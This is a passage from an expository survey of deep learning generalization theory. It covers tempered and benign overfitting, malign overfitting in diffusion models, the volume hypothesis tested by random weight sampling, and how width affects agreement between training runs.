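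| Tempered | Excess error approaches a positive constant | Error stays above the lowest possible but below guessing |
| Catastrophic | Error grows without limit | Error approaches that of guessing, 1 − 1/K |

The nearest-neighbor rule, which copies the label of the closest training example, is tempered. If 10 percent of the labels in a two-class problem are wrong at random, the closest example is mislabeled 10 percent of the time, so the rule's error against the true labels approaches 10 percent as the training set grows. A linear model exactly at the interpolation threshold is catastrophic.

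All three classes occur in kernel regression, which is linear regression on a fixed and possibly infinite list of features. Very wide networks in the lazy regime behave like kernel regression. Mallinar and colleagues find that the excess error approaches (α − 1)σ² if the variance of the i-th feature falls like i^(−α) for some α above 1. A slower decay can be benign, and a decay faster than any power is catastrophic. Their derivation uses approximations from statistical physics that are not fully rigorous, but simulations agree with it closely.

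For lazy ReLU networks on d-dimensional inputs, α is (d + 1)/d, so the excess error approaches σ²/d. That equals the noise variance at d = 1, a tenth of it at d = 10 and a hundredth at d = 100. Overfitting in these networks is therefore tempered in every fixed dimension, though a fixed positive ridge penalty makes the overfitting benign.

Mallinar and colleagues also found tempered overfitting in trained networks. They trained Wide ResNets to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10, with different shares of the training labels flipped. When the networks fit all the labels, test error rose with the share of flipped labels, and more data did not remove the increase. Networks trained to tell the house-number digits 0 and 1 apart behaved the same way when they fit the labels exactly. When training stopped at the best moment, these networks' test error fell toward zero as the data grew, even with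 many flipped labels.

Mallinar and colleagues also saw the change within a single run of a simpler experiment, in which they trained a small ReLU network to predict labels that were always 1 plus random noise. Test error soon came close to the best possible value, but it began to rise once training error dropped below the noise level, which can happen only if the network fits noise. Test error then settled at a constant above the optimum. These datasets were all of moderate size, and they left open whether exact fits are benign or catastrophic in other settings.

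### What is proved for shallow networks

Some theorems do show benign overfitting in neural networks. Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett (2022), in *Benign Overfitting without Linearity*, study networks with one hidden layer that learn to separate two clusters of inputs. An adversary may corrupt a small constant share of the labels. Gradient descent still fits every training label, and the test error barely exceeds the share of corrupted labels if the clusters are far enough apart.

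The proof depends on a very high input dimension, which makes different training inputs almost perpendicular to each other, so fitting one barely affects the others. Frei and colleagues show that the losses of all examples shrink at about the same rate, so the corrupted examples never have a disproportionate effect on the weights. The weights move far from their starting values, so the result is not limited to lazy training, where they would stay close to those values.

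But the input dimension must be at least of order n² log n. For 1,000 examples, that is about seven million numbers per input, before counting the constant in the theorem. By comparison, CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 numbers each. The network can have any width, even a single hidden unit. One unit already has a weight for every entry of the input, which is far more weights than there are examples, so the spare capacity comes from the input dimension rather than the width.

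Kornowski, Yehudai and Shamir (2023), in *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks*, also find that the outcome depends on dimension. In their task the right answer is always +1, and each training label is flipped to −1 with probability q. They analyze two-layer networks that satisfy the stationarity conditions for maximizing the margin. Lyu and Li showed that training approaches these conditions. For one-dimensional inputs, the error is tempered and lies between constant multiples of q⁵ and √q when the dataset is large. The lower bound comes from runs of five neighboring examples whose labels are all flipped. The network must output the wrong sign throughout at least one of the gaps between the examples in each run, and a fixed share of all examples lies in such runs.

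Kornowski and colleagues prove that in high dimensions, the error shrinks exponentially as the dimension grows if the network comes close to the widest margin. Their experiments show a gradual change from tempered to benign overfitting at intermediate dimensions. Most of these results do not depend on the network's width, as long as the network can fit the data.

Architectural details also affect whether overfitting is benign. Without bias terms, the same kind of network can overfit catastrophically. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term* (Kondo, 2025) proves that overfitting in linear classifiers can still be benign with a bias term, but the conditions can be slightly harder to meet because they sometimes require a higher dimension. For deeper networks, *Deep lifts* (2026) gives an upper bound on the error when an adversary corrupts a constant share of the labels. The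 bound levels off above zero, which is consistent with tempered overfitting, but the actual error could be lower.

### Other norms and a fixed number of dimensions

Most of this theory concerns Euclidean length, which gradient descent tends to minimize. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, extend it to solutions that minimize other norms. They find that overfitting can be benign for a family of norms, including the largest absolute value, which Adam tends to minimize in some settings.

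The conditions differ between norms, however. In the example with 100,000 small directions, if the inputs are Gaussian and the labels have variance 1, their analysis implies that weights of about 0.04 on the small directions are enough to fit all 1,000 labels. The solution that minimizes the largest weight therefore has no weight above about 0.04, even on the ten directions that matter. If one of those has a true weight of 1, this solution misses nearly all of it, whereas the Euclidean solution keeps 99 percent.

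Earlier work had shown benign overfitting with Gaussian inputs for the sum of absolute values, a norm that favors sparse solutions. Barzilai and Shamir prove that this can fail when the input entries are suitably scaled random signs instead. There is then a constant probability that the excess error grows at least as fast as σ² log n, so that more data makes the solution worse.

Benign overfitting also fails for a broad class of smooth functions when the dimension stays fixed. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues, 2026) considers functions that fit all the noisy data while keeping their derivatives nearly as small as possible. It proves that, for a certain range of smoothness measures, the excess error of every such function stays above a positive constant, however many examples there are.

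If n examples fill a region of fixed dimension, each has a neighborhood with a volume of about 1/n to itself. A smooth function that fits a wrong label must stay close to it over a fixed share of that neighborhood, which creates a spike of bad predictions. Since a constant share of the n labels is wrong, the spikes together fill a constant share of the space. More data doesn't reduce that share, because the number of spikes grows as fast as each one shrinks. Functions with much larger derivatives could have narrower spikes, and the lower bound is weaker for them, but a bias toward smoothness rules them out.

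The loss function used to measure test error can also affect whether overfitting is tempered or catastrophic. Karhadkar and colleagues cite a result by Joshi and colleagues for two-layer networks with one-dimensional inputs and the smallest possible weights. Overfitting in these networks is tempered under absolute error and catastrophic under squared error.

### Diffusion models, where overfitting is malign

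In all the cases so far, the model should ignore the noise, but a diffusion model has to predict it. The model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. To train it, engineers add random noise to a real image and have a network predict that noise, using squared error as the loss. This is a regression problem, so one might expect very large networks to overfit benignly.

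Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*. They trained U-Nets, a common type of image network, with 29,000 to 240 million parameters on 512 to 8,192 small grayscale photographs of faces from the CelebA collection. Each photograph had a fixed number m of noisy copies, and training ran for two million steps without regularization. They also derived exact curves for a random-feature model, in which training adjusts only the last layer.

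As the U-Nets grew, test loss fell, rose to a peak and fell again, but leveled off above its first minimum. The theory gives a curve of the same shape and explains where each part begins. Here n is the number of images and p is the number of random features.

| Model size | Test loss | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| p below n | Falls | Bias shrinks |
| p between n and nm | Rises | Variance grows, and bias begins to grow |
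| p near nm | Peaks | Variance is largest |
| p above nm | Falls to a high plateau | Variance shrinks, but bias stays high |

The peak is at nm random features because the model has to fit m noisy copies of each of the n images. Each random feature has one adjustable weight per pixel, so the threshold in parameters is nm times the number of pixels. For 2,048 images of 1,024 pixels with eight copies each, this is about 17 million parameters. The U-Nets peaked near the sizes this formula gives, but Urfin and colleagues do not expect such a close match in general, because convolutional networks reuse their weights across the image.

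In practice, engineers draw fresh noise each time an image is used in training, so m is about the number of passes through the data. It was around 2,000 for two well-known image models. With m that large, the peak lies at sizes far beyond the ones people train, but test loss still begins to rise at about p = n, whatever m is. Networks in practice are therefore on the rising part of the curve.

The bias grows because the training loss is minimized by a different function from the one the network should ideally learn. The ideal function is the score, which gives the direction of change that makes a noisy picture look more like a face in general. But the best predictor of the noise added to copies of the training images is the empirical score, which points from a noisy picture back toward the training images themselves. A model that learned the empirical score perfectly would generate copies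 of its training data.

Urfin and colleagues tested networks on fresh noise added to the training images and on new images. The largest networks did extremely well on the fresh noise, so in that sense they generalized, but they did worse on new images. Both results occurred because the networks had come close to the empirical score, a function that the training images completely determine. Larger networks with more noisy copies approach this function more closely. Added capacity thus makes the learned function more determinate here, but it does so by bringing the network closer to memorizing the training images.

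Whether overfitting is benign depends on the number of noisy copies of each image. With one copy per image, the random-feature model is in the usual regression setting, and its test loss past the peak falls below its minimum before the peak. With two copies, overfitting is already visibly harmful. As the number of copies goes to infinity, the peak disappears and the best unregularized model is small.

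Larger models do better again when they are regularized. With the best ridge penalty for each size, the test loss of the random-feature model falls steadily as the model grows. Early stopping had the same effect on the U-Nets, and a large network stopped at the best moment had a lower test loss than any fully trained smaller one. Urfin and colleagues explain this with earlier findings that the time a network takes to learn the general structure of the images does not depend on the number of training images, while the time it takes to memorize them is proportional to that number. A large dataset therefore leaves a long interval between the two in which to stop training. With early stopping, increasing the number of noisy copies also improved the generated images.

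One exception to this pattern was the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images. It still showed double descent in the early-stopped networks. The researchers suspect this is because they chose the stopping time by test loss, which is an imperfect guide to image quality. Their experiments used a single collection of photographs and networks much smaller than the leading image generators, so we don't yet know whether the same sizes and thresholds matter there.

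## Whether extra parameters favor good solutions without gradient descent

In the theory so far, gradient descent or an explicit rule such as minimum norm selects among the exact fits. The volume hypothesis holds that good solutions take up most of the volume of exact fits, so this selection would matter much less. Huang and colleagues had suggested a similar idea, but Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) proposed the hypothesis in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* and tested it with a method called Guess and Check, which redraws all of a network's weights at random until the network fits every training example. The result is a random sample from the exact fits, so its test error shows how well the architecture and the data do without an optimizer.

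### Many weight settings, few functions

A large network can represent far more functions that fit the data badly elsewhere than functions that fit it well everywhere. But Guess and Check draws weights, not functions, and some functions correspond to many more weight settings than others. Consider a single unit with two inputs, each 0 or 1, that outputs 1 if

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b > 0

and 0 otherwise. Let w₁, w₂ and b each be −1, 0 or 1. The 27 possible settings compute 13 different functions. Twelve settings always output 0, four always output 1, and the other eleven each compute a function of their own.

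Now suppose the training data require an output of 0 on the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 0). Four functions fit.

| Function | Output on (0, 1) | Output on (1, 1) | Number of settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| x₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ and not x₁ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Guess and Check returns the constant function 80 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent if it chose among the four functions with equal probability.

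*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) summarizes evidence of the same imbalance in real networks. Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2019) studied the map from parameters to functions and found that the probability of drawing a given function varies by orders of magnitude. It falls roughly exponentially with the length of the function's description, so random weights favor simple functions. Mingard and colleagues (2025) found a similar relation and showed that changing the random weights to make the network more chaotic weakens this preference and harms generalization. Mingard and colleagues (2021) had argued that SGD behaves much like random sampling from the exact fits, but their argument relies on strong assumptions such as infinite width, so it does not directly apply to networks of practical size.

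A preference for simple functions helps only if the right function is simple in the same sense. If the right answer in the example is "x₁ and x₂", Guess and Check is wrong on (1, 1) most of the time. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue more generally that no theorem connects the simplicity of an individual fitted model to good generalization, so an explanation that appeals to simplicity needs a further assumption about the problem.

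### When a small network could have produced the labels

One such assumption is that some small network computes the right answers. To see why it helps, let p be the probability that a random draw computes the true function, and suppose all training labels are correct. A function with test error ε fits n training examples with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). If this is much smaller than p, Guess and Check will probably draw the true function before it accepts one with an error of ε or more. The test error is therefore unlikely to be much above

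log(1/p) / n.

Even with p as small as 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the formula gives an error of only 2.3 percent for 10,000 examples, although the search would take far too long to run.

Buzaglo and colleagues (2024) showed that p can be much larger than one would expect from the number of parameters. Suppose a network with w units per layer computes the true function, and we draw the weights of a network with W units per layer at random. The large network computes the same function if w units in each layer copy the small network and the rest are switched off. In the *Deep lifts* version of this argument, strongly negative biases switch the extra units off, so those units output zero and their outgoing weights can take any value. Only the biases and the weights leaving the w active units matter. Those weights are about wW of the W² in each layer, or about 1 percent if w = 10 and W = 1,000.

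The amount of data needed therefore depends mainly on the smallest network that could have produced the labels. Buzaglo and colleagues assume that each weight takes one of a limited set of values and, in their main result, that the labels contain no noise. *Deep lifts* extends the argument to continuous weights. The argument then has to include slightly changed copies of the small network, so the bound is better when small changes to that network's weights barely affect its output. The paper's result for wrong labels, mentioned earlier, also requires enough extra width to memorize them.

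But the bound on test error in *Deep lifts* still grows in proportion to W and to the large network's depth. The bound shows that extra parameters do much less harm than their number suggests, but it doesn't show that they help.

The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory, which describes this kind of redundancy with an effective number of parameters. This number measures how fast the volume of good weight settings shrinks as we require a lower loss. If the volume with a loss within ε of the minimum shrinks like ε^λ, apart from logarithmic factors, the effective number of parameters is 2λ. In a model without redundant weights, this equals the actual number. The model a(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), for example, has three weights. If the target is a nonzero linear function, doubling a and halving b₁ and b₂ changes nothing, and the effective number is two. If the target is zero everywhere,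 a = 0 is enough whatever b₁ and b₂ are, and the effective number is one. The simpler function thus takes up far more volume at small ε. *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, a post about the theory, concludes that "overparametrized" networks are not really overparameterized.

### What width does to random functions

Once a network is wide, adding more units barely changes the distribution of functions that random weights produce. In a network with one hidden layer of k units, the output is a sum of k random contributions, which designers usually scale by 1/√k so that the output's typical size doesn't grow with k. By the central limit theorem, the outputs on any set of inputs approach a joint Gaussian distribution as k grows. The limit is a Gaussian process whose correlations depend on the architecture and how the weights are drawn, but not on k. A network with a million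 hidden units has a thousand times as many parameters as one with a thousand, yet random weights give both nearly the same distribution of functions. Deeper networks behave the same way if all their hidden layers become wide.

Whether Guess and Check generalizes in a very wide network therefore depends on these correlations. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, Gaussian weights and no biases, the outputs on two inputs have a correlation of 0.88 if the inputs are 30 degrees apart and 0.32 if they are at right angles. Fitting one input's label therefore shifts the predictions on similar inputs in the same direction. If the outputs on different inputs were independent, the training labels would carry no information about new inputs, and Guess and Check would do no better than chance.

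### Experiments with a handful of images

Chiang and colleagues reported that Guess and Check reached test accuracy comparable to SGD's. According to their slides, *Loss landscape is all you need*, they used LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 weights, to distinguish two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10 images given between 2 and 32 training examples. Bad fits existed, since the same network could classify all the training images correctly and 10,000 test images wrongly.

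Larger weights alone can lower the loss of a network that already fits the data. So when Chiang and colleagues compared Guess and Check with SGD, they normalized the weights before computing the loss and grouped networks with similar losses. They acknowledged that SGD did much better without this grouping, because most networks from Guess and Check had higher losses. Within the groups, the two methods did about equally well, and wider networks did better.

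Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced both results to details of the setup. Chiang and colleagues had drawn each starting weight between −1 and 1, which is large for such a network. These weights make the outputs so large that the loss and its gradient nearly vanish as soon as the network classifies the training images correctly, so SGD practically stops. Peleg and Hein collected 2,000 exact fits from each method on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7.

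| Method | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guess and Check | 82.8% |
| SGD, weights start between −1 and 1 | 83.6% |
| SGD, standard smaller starting weights | 96.3% |

Smaller weights did not affect Guess and Check, because rescaling a layer of this network does not change its classifications. Peleg and Hein also used SGD to further train networks that Guess and Check had found, and almost all of them improved. Good solutions were therefore easy to reach by gradient descent but made up only a small share of the volume of exact fits.

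They then varied the width of three kinds of network. SGD did better in wider networks, while the average accuracy of Guess and Check stayed about the same, apart from a slight improvement among the narrowest LeNets on CIFAR-10. The probability that a random network fit the training data did not change with width either. We would expect both results if the distribution over functions has nearly converged. The improvement that Chiang and colleagues saw in wider networks depended on how they normalized the loss, and losses normalized that way are not comparable across widths. With a different normalization, Guess and Check became less accurate at a given loss as the network got wider.

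By contrast, adding layers made Guess and Check do worse, while SGD did worse or stayed the same. Deeper random networks were also less likely to fit the training data. Peleg and Hein attribute the worse performance to the architecture, since it affected both methods, but they do not claim that depth is harmful when there is more data.

All these experiments had to be small. A random classifier fits 16 two-class labels with probability 1 in 65,536 and 32 with probability about 1 in 4 billion. Networks can have better odds, but the number of networks Guess and Check must sample still grows exponentially with the number of examples.

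### Larger training sets

Pakman and colleagues estimated the volumes without drawing random weights until some happened to fit the training data. They used Wang–Landau sampling, a method from statistical physics, on networks whose weights are all either 1 or −1. The algorithm repeatedly flips a few weights and keeps a running estimate of how many weight settings have each combination of training and test accuracy. It is less likely to accept a move to a combination with a high estimate, which pushes the search toward rare combinations such as exact fits. Once it visits all combinations about equally often, the estimates give their relative volumes.

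The next table compares the most common test accuracy among the exact fits with the average accuracy of gradient descent, for a network with about 76,000 weights that sorts images into ten classes. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing.

| Dataset | Training images | Typical random fit | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% |
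| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% |

As the training set grows from 30 to 600 images, the accuracy gap between gradient descent and the typical random fit shrinks from 30 to 14 percentage points on MNIST and from 27 to 9 on Fashion-MNIST. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate. The MNIST result supports this less strongly than it appears to, because the gap has to narrow as both accuracies approach 100 percent. The typical random fit on MNIST makes 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600, but on Fashion-MNIST the ratio falls from 1.7 to 1.4.

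With more data, the test accuracies of the exact fits also clustered more tightly around the most common value. Extra width had a smaller effect. Doubling the units in the main hidden layer raised the typical accuracy by 0.8 to 2.4 points in five of six comparisons. An extra layer helped in some cases and hurt in others.

The most favorable evidence for the volume hypothesis comes from Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*. They used simulated molecular dynamics to sample the weights of networks with up to a million parameters, on larger datasets than Guess and Check can handle. Typical weight settings with low training loss generalized at least as well as those SGD found. But the advantage over SGD shrank as the networks got wider and had disappeared at a width of 1,000.

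Good solutions can also take up less volume than worse ones, contrary to the expectation that solutions with more volume generalize better. In the experiments described earlier, Fan and colleagues compared solutions that all fit the smallest training set. The solutions found by training on that set alone had the largest volume, but those found by training on more data generalized better.

Volume can also be measured around a network that gradient descent has already trained. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added small random changes to all the weights of Qwen2.5 language models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The share of changes that improved accuracy on a task rose with model size. The changes were also more specialized in larger models, where ranking 500 changes by their effect on each of seven tasks gave less similar rankings across tasks. Gan and Isola could find useful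 solutions by guessing only because pretraining had already put the weights in a good region.

### Matrix factorization, where width and depth have opposite effects

Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, analyzed Guess and Check in matrix factorization, with and without nonlinear units. The task, as before, is to recover a table from partial measurements by writing it as a product of matrices. Width is the inner dimension of the product, and depth is the number of matrices. They proved that as width grows, Guess and Check falls to chance, the performance of a single random draw that ignores the training data.

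A 2-by-2 table shows why. Write it as a product of two random matrices of width k, with independent weights of mean zero and equal variance. If k = 1, the table has rank one, so

(top left) × (bottom right) = (top right) × (bottom left).

Three entries then determine the fourth, as long as the entry diagonally opposite the missing one is not zero. At a larger width k, the two products are no longer equal, and their correlation is exactly 1/k, which is 0.1 at a width of 10 and 0.001 at a width of 1,000.

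Each entry of the product matrix is a sum of k random terms, so with suitable scaling the entries approach independent Gaussian variables as the width k grows. Guess and Check keeps only the draws in which the measured entries are right. In the limit the other entries are independent of the measured ones, so the data don't change their distribution. The linear model with a random start had the same problem, since training left part of the starting weights unchanged. Wide image networks avoid it to some extent because their outputs on similar images remain correlated at every width. Entries in a table have no such similarity, and the only useful connection between them, the low rank of narrow products, disappears in the limit.

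Alexander and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a 5-by-5 table with 15 measurements. The table has 25 entries, so the measurements leave ten degrees of freedom. A rank-one table has only nine free numbers, so 15 suitable measurements can be enough for a method that prefers low rank. Guess and Check, which samples at random, and gradient descent both fit the same measurements with the same architecture. As the factorization got wider, the error of Guess and Check rose to the level of chance. Gradient descent did well at every width, because from a small initialization it builds up the table one rank-one piece at a time.

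Guess and Check improved with depth, and Alexander and colleagues also proved a theorem to this effect. Depth helps because multiplying many random matrices stretches some directions much more than others, which brings the product closer to rank one. For 5-by-5 matrices with independent Gaussian entries, a standard result on random products implies that each additional factor shrinks the ratio of the second singular value to the first by about 13 percent in the long run. Ten additional factors reduce the ratio to about a quarter of its value, and fifty to about a thousandth. With hidden layers of 100 units, each factor shrinks the ratio by only about 0.5 percent, so depth has to grow roughly in proportion to width to have the same effect.

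These theorems concern matrix factorization, which is far simpler than the networks people use, and they describe what happens as width or depth becomes very large. Alexander and colleagues conclude that even in simple settings there may be no simple answer to whether networks need gradient descent to generalize.

The evidence on depth in other networks is mixed. Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, estimated volumes for a small fully connected network that had to separate two-dimensional spirals. The exact fits that took up the most volume had very high test accuracy, and their accuracy increased with depth. In Peleg and Hein's image experiments, by contrast, depth made random fits worse. A deeper architecture can concentrate the volume on a particular kind of function, such as tables of nearly rank one, but this helps only when the right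 answer is of that kind.

Without gradient descent, added depth has been shown to narrow the range of likely functions in some settings, but added width has not. Once a network is wide, adding width leaves the distribution over functions nearly unchanged, and before that point it can remove a useful restriction. The better test accuracy of wider networks in practice must therefore come largely from how gradient descent uses the extra width, which depends on choices such as the scale of the initial weights.

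## Whether larger networks agree more from one training run to the next

Extra width helps networks trained by gradient descent, but two runs of the same wide network may still learn different functions. *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks* (Sarwate, 2023) calls it churn when two models predict differently on the same test input. The causes include the starting weights, the order of the examples, the choice of training data and the parallel calculations on graphics processors. Theorists usually group these causes into the sample of training inputs, the random errors in the labels, and the random seed.

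### Splitting the variance by source

Suppose we train a network many times, each time with new training inputs, label noise and seed, and measure the variance of the predictions on a given input. If two runs differ only in their seeds, their expected squared disagreement is twice the variance that remains when the training data are fixed, as in the earlier calculation for linear models.

Dividing the total variance among the sources is harder, because two sources can have a joint effect that neither has alone. For example, a prediction might equal a × b, where the training sample determines a, the seed determines b, and each is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. For any training sample, the average prediction over seeds is zero, so the sample alone explains none of the variance. The same is true of the seed. The prediction's variance is 1, and all of it comes from the interaction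 between the two.

Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*, give each source of randomness and each combination of sources its own variance term. They prove that this is the only split that treats all the sources alike and stays consistent when we average over some of them. Other methods assign the interaction between sources to whichever source they separate last. Neal and colleagues, for instance, count it as variance from the seed, but the opposite order would count it as variance from the training sample. When we measure agreement between runs on the same data, the interaction should count as variance from the seed, because fixing the data does not remove it.

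### Predictions from random-feature models

In a random-feature model, training adjusts only the output weights, so the seed determines which features the model can use. Adlam and Pennington solved this model for Gaussian inputs and noisy linear labels, with the number of examples, the input dimension and the width all growing in proportion. In *Double Trouble in Double Descent* (2020), d'Ascoli, Refinetti and colleagues solved nearly the same model with methods from statistical physics. The findings below combine their results for models with almost no ridge penalty.

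| Part of the test error | At the interpolation threshold | Far past the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Bias (error of the average prediction) | Finite | Constant |
| Training sample alone | Finite | Constant |
| Training sample with label noise | Finite | Constant |
| Seed alone | Finite | Falls to zero |
| Seed with training sample | Grows without limit | Falls to zero |
| Seed with training sample and label noise | Grows without limit | Falls to zero |

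The peak in test error comes from interactions between the seed and the training sample. At the threshold there are as many random features as examples, and whether the fit is badly conditioned depends on how the particular features respond to the inputs. Label noise makes the peak higher, but the peak can occur without it. Averaging the predictions of many models removes the peak, whether the models differ in seed or in training sample. Adlam and Pennington find that averaging over seeds is usually more efficient for narrow models, while averaging over samples is more efficient for wide ones, whose predictions depend little on the seed.

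Past the interpolation threshold, the variance due to the random seed falls in inverse proportion to the width. Geiger, Jacot and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning*, had derived the corresponding rate for neural networks. Random fluctuations of the output shrink in proportion to N^(−1/4), where N is the number of parameters. In a deep, fully connected network, N grows roughly as the square of the width, so halving the typical fluctuation takes four times the width, or sixteen times the parameters. The rate does not hold close to the threshold.

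d'Ascoli and colleagues show that, in this model, the average prediction over infinitely many seeds has the same test error at every width past the threshold. Extra width makes the runs agree more by bringing each one closer to that average, but it does not reduce the average's error. They found similar behavior in five-layer networks trained close to the lazy regime on a simplified version of CIFAR-10, where the test error of an average over 20 seeds was roughly flat past the threshold.

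Models trained from different seeds can make similar errors even when those errors come from fitting noise. In *Triple descent and the Two Kinds of Overfitting* (d'Ascoli, Sagun and Biroli, 2020), test error has two separate peaks as the training set grows, provided that the labels are very noisy. One peak occurs when the number of examples matches the number of parameters, and averaging predictions over seeds suppresses it. The other occurs when the number of examples matches the input dimension. It comes only from overfitting the label noise, and averaging does not remove it because the error is much the same from seed to seed.

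### Measurements on image networks

Neal and colleagues measured these effects in networks with one hidden layer, trained on CIFAR-10 and the SVHN house numbers without weight decay or early stopping. At each width, they trained a hundred networks, with ten seeds for each of ten training samples. Once the networks were overparameterized, the variance from the seed fell steadily with width. The variance from the training sample rose slowly and then leveled off, so it made up most of the total in the widest networks. In a simpler task, they trained a hundred networks to fit a noisy sine curve from 80 points. The learned curves differed visibly at a width of 15 and were much more alike at widths of 1,000 and 10,000.

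In *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020) split the CIFAR-10 training images into two halves and trained a ResNet-34 on each, repeating this with three random splits for every width. As the networks got wider, the variance between their predictions rose and then fell, while the bias only fell. The same pattern appeared with other architectures, datasets and loss functions. Because the two networks in each pair had different training images as well as different seeds, the experiment doesn't show how much of the variance came from the seed. Deeper networks had lower bias but higher variance, so the gain in agreement from width may not extend to depth.

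In most of these experiments the bias was larger than the variance, so test error fell steadily even while the variance was rising. Disagreement between runs can therefore peak without a visible peak in test error. Because the bias was larger, most of the squared error came from the average prediction, and training another network with a new seed would not reveal it.

### How the scaling of the weights changes the limit

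The random-feature calculation of d'Ascoli and colleagues assumes that the network outputs zero before training or that its initial output is subtracted, and neither is true in ordinary training. In the standard scaling, the initial output has the same typical size at every width, and very wide networks keep part of it after training because they train lazily.

A single training example shows how much can survive. Take a very wide ReLU network with one hidden layer and train only its output weights, until it gives the label y on the input x₁. For a new input x₂ of the same length, the final prediction is

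f₀(x₂) + ρ(y − f₀(x₁)),

where f₀ is the untrained network and ρ is the correlation between its outputs on the two inputs across seeds. If these outputs have variance s², the variance of the final prediction is

s²(1 − ρ²).

Just over a fifth of the initial variance remains for inputs 30 degrees apart (ρ = 0.88, as in the previous section), and about nine-tenths remains for inputs at right angles (ρ = 0.32). Neither share depends on the width. More training examples reduce the variance further, but some of it remains at infinite width unless the data fully determine the prediction.

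Neal and colleagues describe the variance from the random seed as vanishing as width grows, although they used a standard scaling. Their measurements cannot establish this, since a curve that falls over the tested widths may still level off above zero. The rate from Geiger and colleagues describes fluctuations due to finite width, and any part of the initial function that survives training adds further variation between runs.

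The limit changes if designers divide the output by the width N instead of √N and increase the learning rate to match. *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues, 2023) explains the difference. The next table shows every quantity relative to its value at a width of 1.

| Width | Initial output, divided by √N | Change in features, divided by √N | Initial output, divided by N | Change in features, divided by N |
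|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 |

When the divisor is N, the initial function shrinks to zero as width grows, but the features still change during training. Different seeds therefore lead to the same function in the limit of infinite width, for a fixed length of training.

### Agreement across widths

Vyas and colleagues tested whether networks of practical size come close to this limit. They trained image networks and Transformers of many widths with the second scaling, mostly on data the networks saw only once. Wide networks had nearly the same loss throughout training and gave nearly the same outputs on individual test inputs. The width needed for the loss curves to nearly match depended on the task.

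| Task | Width needed | Length of training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m, five million small images | 128 | One pass |
| ImageNet photographs | About 512 | Four passes, with heavy random changes to the images |
| Wikitext-103, text from Wikipedia | About 4,000 | One pass |

These widths are within the range that engineers use; the largest GPT-3 model has a width of 12,288. But on the harder tasks, the narrower networks diverged from the wider ones as training went on, so longer training requires more width for the same agreement. Vyas and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to a fixed training time. In each comparison of seeds, they also gave all the networks the same examples in the same order, so their estimates of variance cover only the starting weights.

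Widening these networks also changed what the runs agreed on. When each training example was seen only once, a single wide network did better than a large ensemble of narrow ones. If width only reduced random variation between runs, the ensemble would have matched the wide network, as it does in the random-feature model past the threshold. The narrow networks shared an error that averaging could not remove, and this error was much larger than their variance. Vyas and colleagues trace part of it to the features of narrow networks, which make some components of the task slower to learn.

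Repeated passes through the same data weakened the agreement. On 200,000 images with correct labels, differences in test performance between wide networks still shrank to almost nothing, but their small remaining training losses did not converge. On 50,000 images with half the labels wrong, networks of different widths behaved very differently, the random seed caused much more variance, and some ensembles of narrower networks beat ensembles of wider ones. That last result is closer to the advice of Geiger and colleagues, who suggest using a fixed amount of computation to train several networks just past the interpolation threshold and averaging their outputs. Whether this works better than using wider networks seems to depend on how much the networks learn their features and how much noise they fit.

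### Comparing decision regions

A test set can only measure agreement at the test inputs. Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, also compared networks between images. They picked three CIFAR-10 training images at random, which define a plane in the space of all possible images. They then recorded the class each network predicted at 2,500 points on that plane around the three images. Their reproducibility score is the share of points on which two networks agree, averaged over 500 such planes. The next table gives the scores for networks trained with SGD.

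| Network | Agreement between runs | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.7% | 95.3% |
| VGG-19 | 80.9% | 93.1% |
| Vision Transformer | 75.1% | 75.5% |
| MLP-Mixer | 66.5% | 82.0% |

Two ResNet-18s with this accuracy can disagree on at most 9.4 percent of test images, but they disagreed on about 16 percent of the points in the planes. The Vision Transformers agreed with one another more often than the MLP-Mixers did, although they were less accurate. Agreement also depended on the optimizer. ResNet-18s trained with Adam agreed on 79.8 percent of points, while those trained with SGD and a method that seeks flat minima agreed on 87.2 percent.

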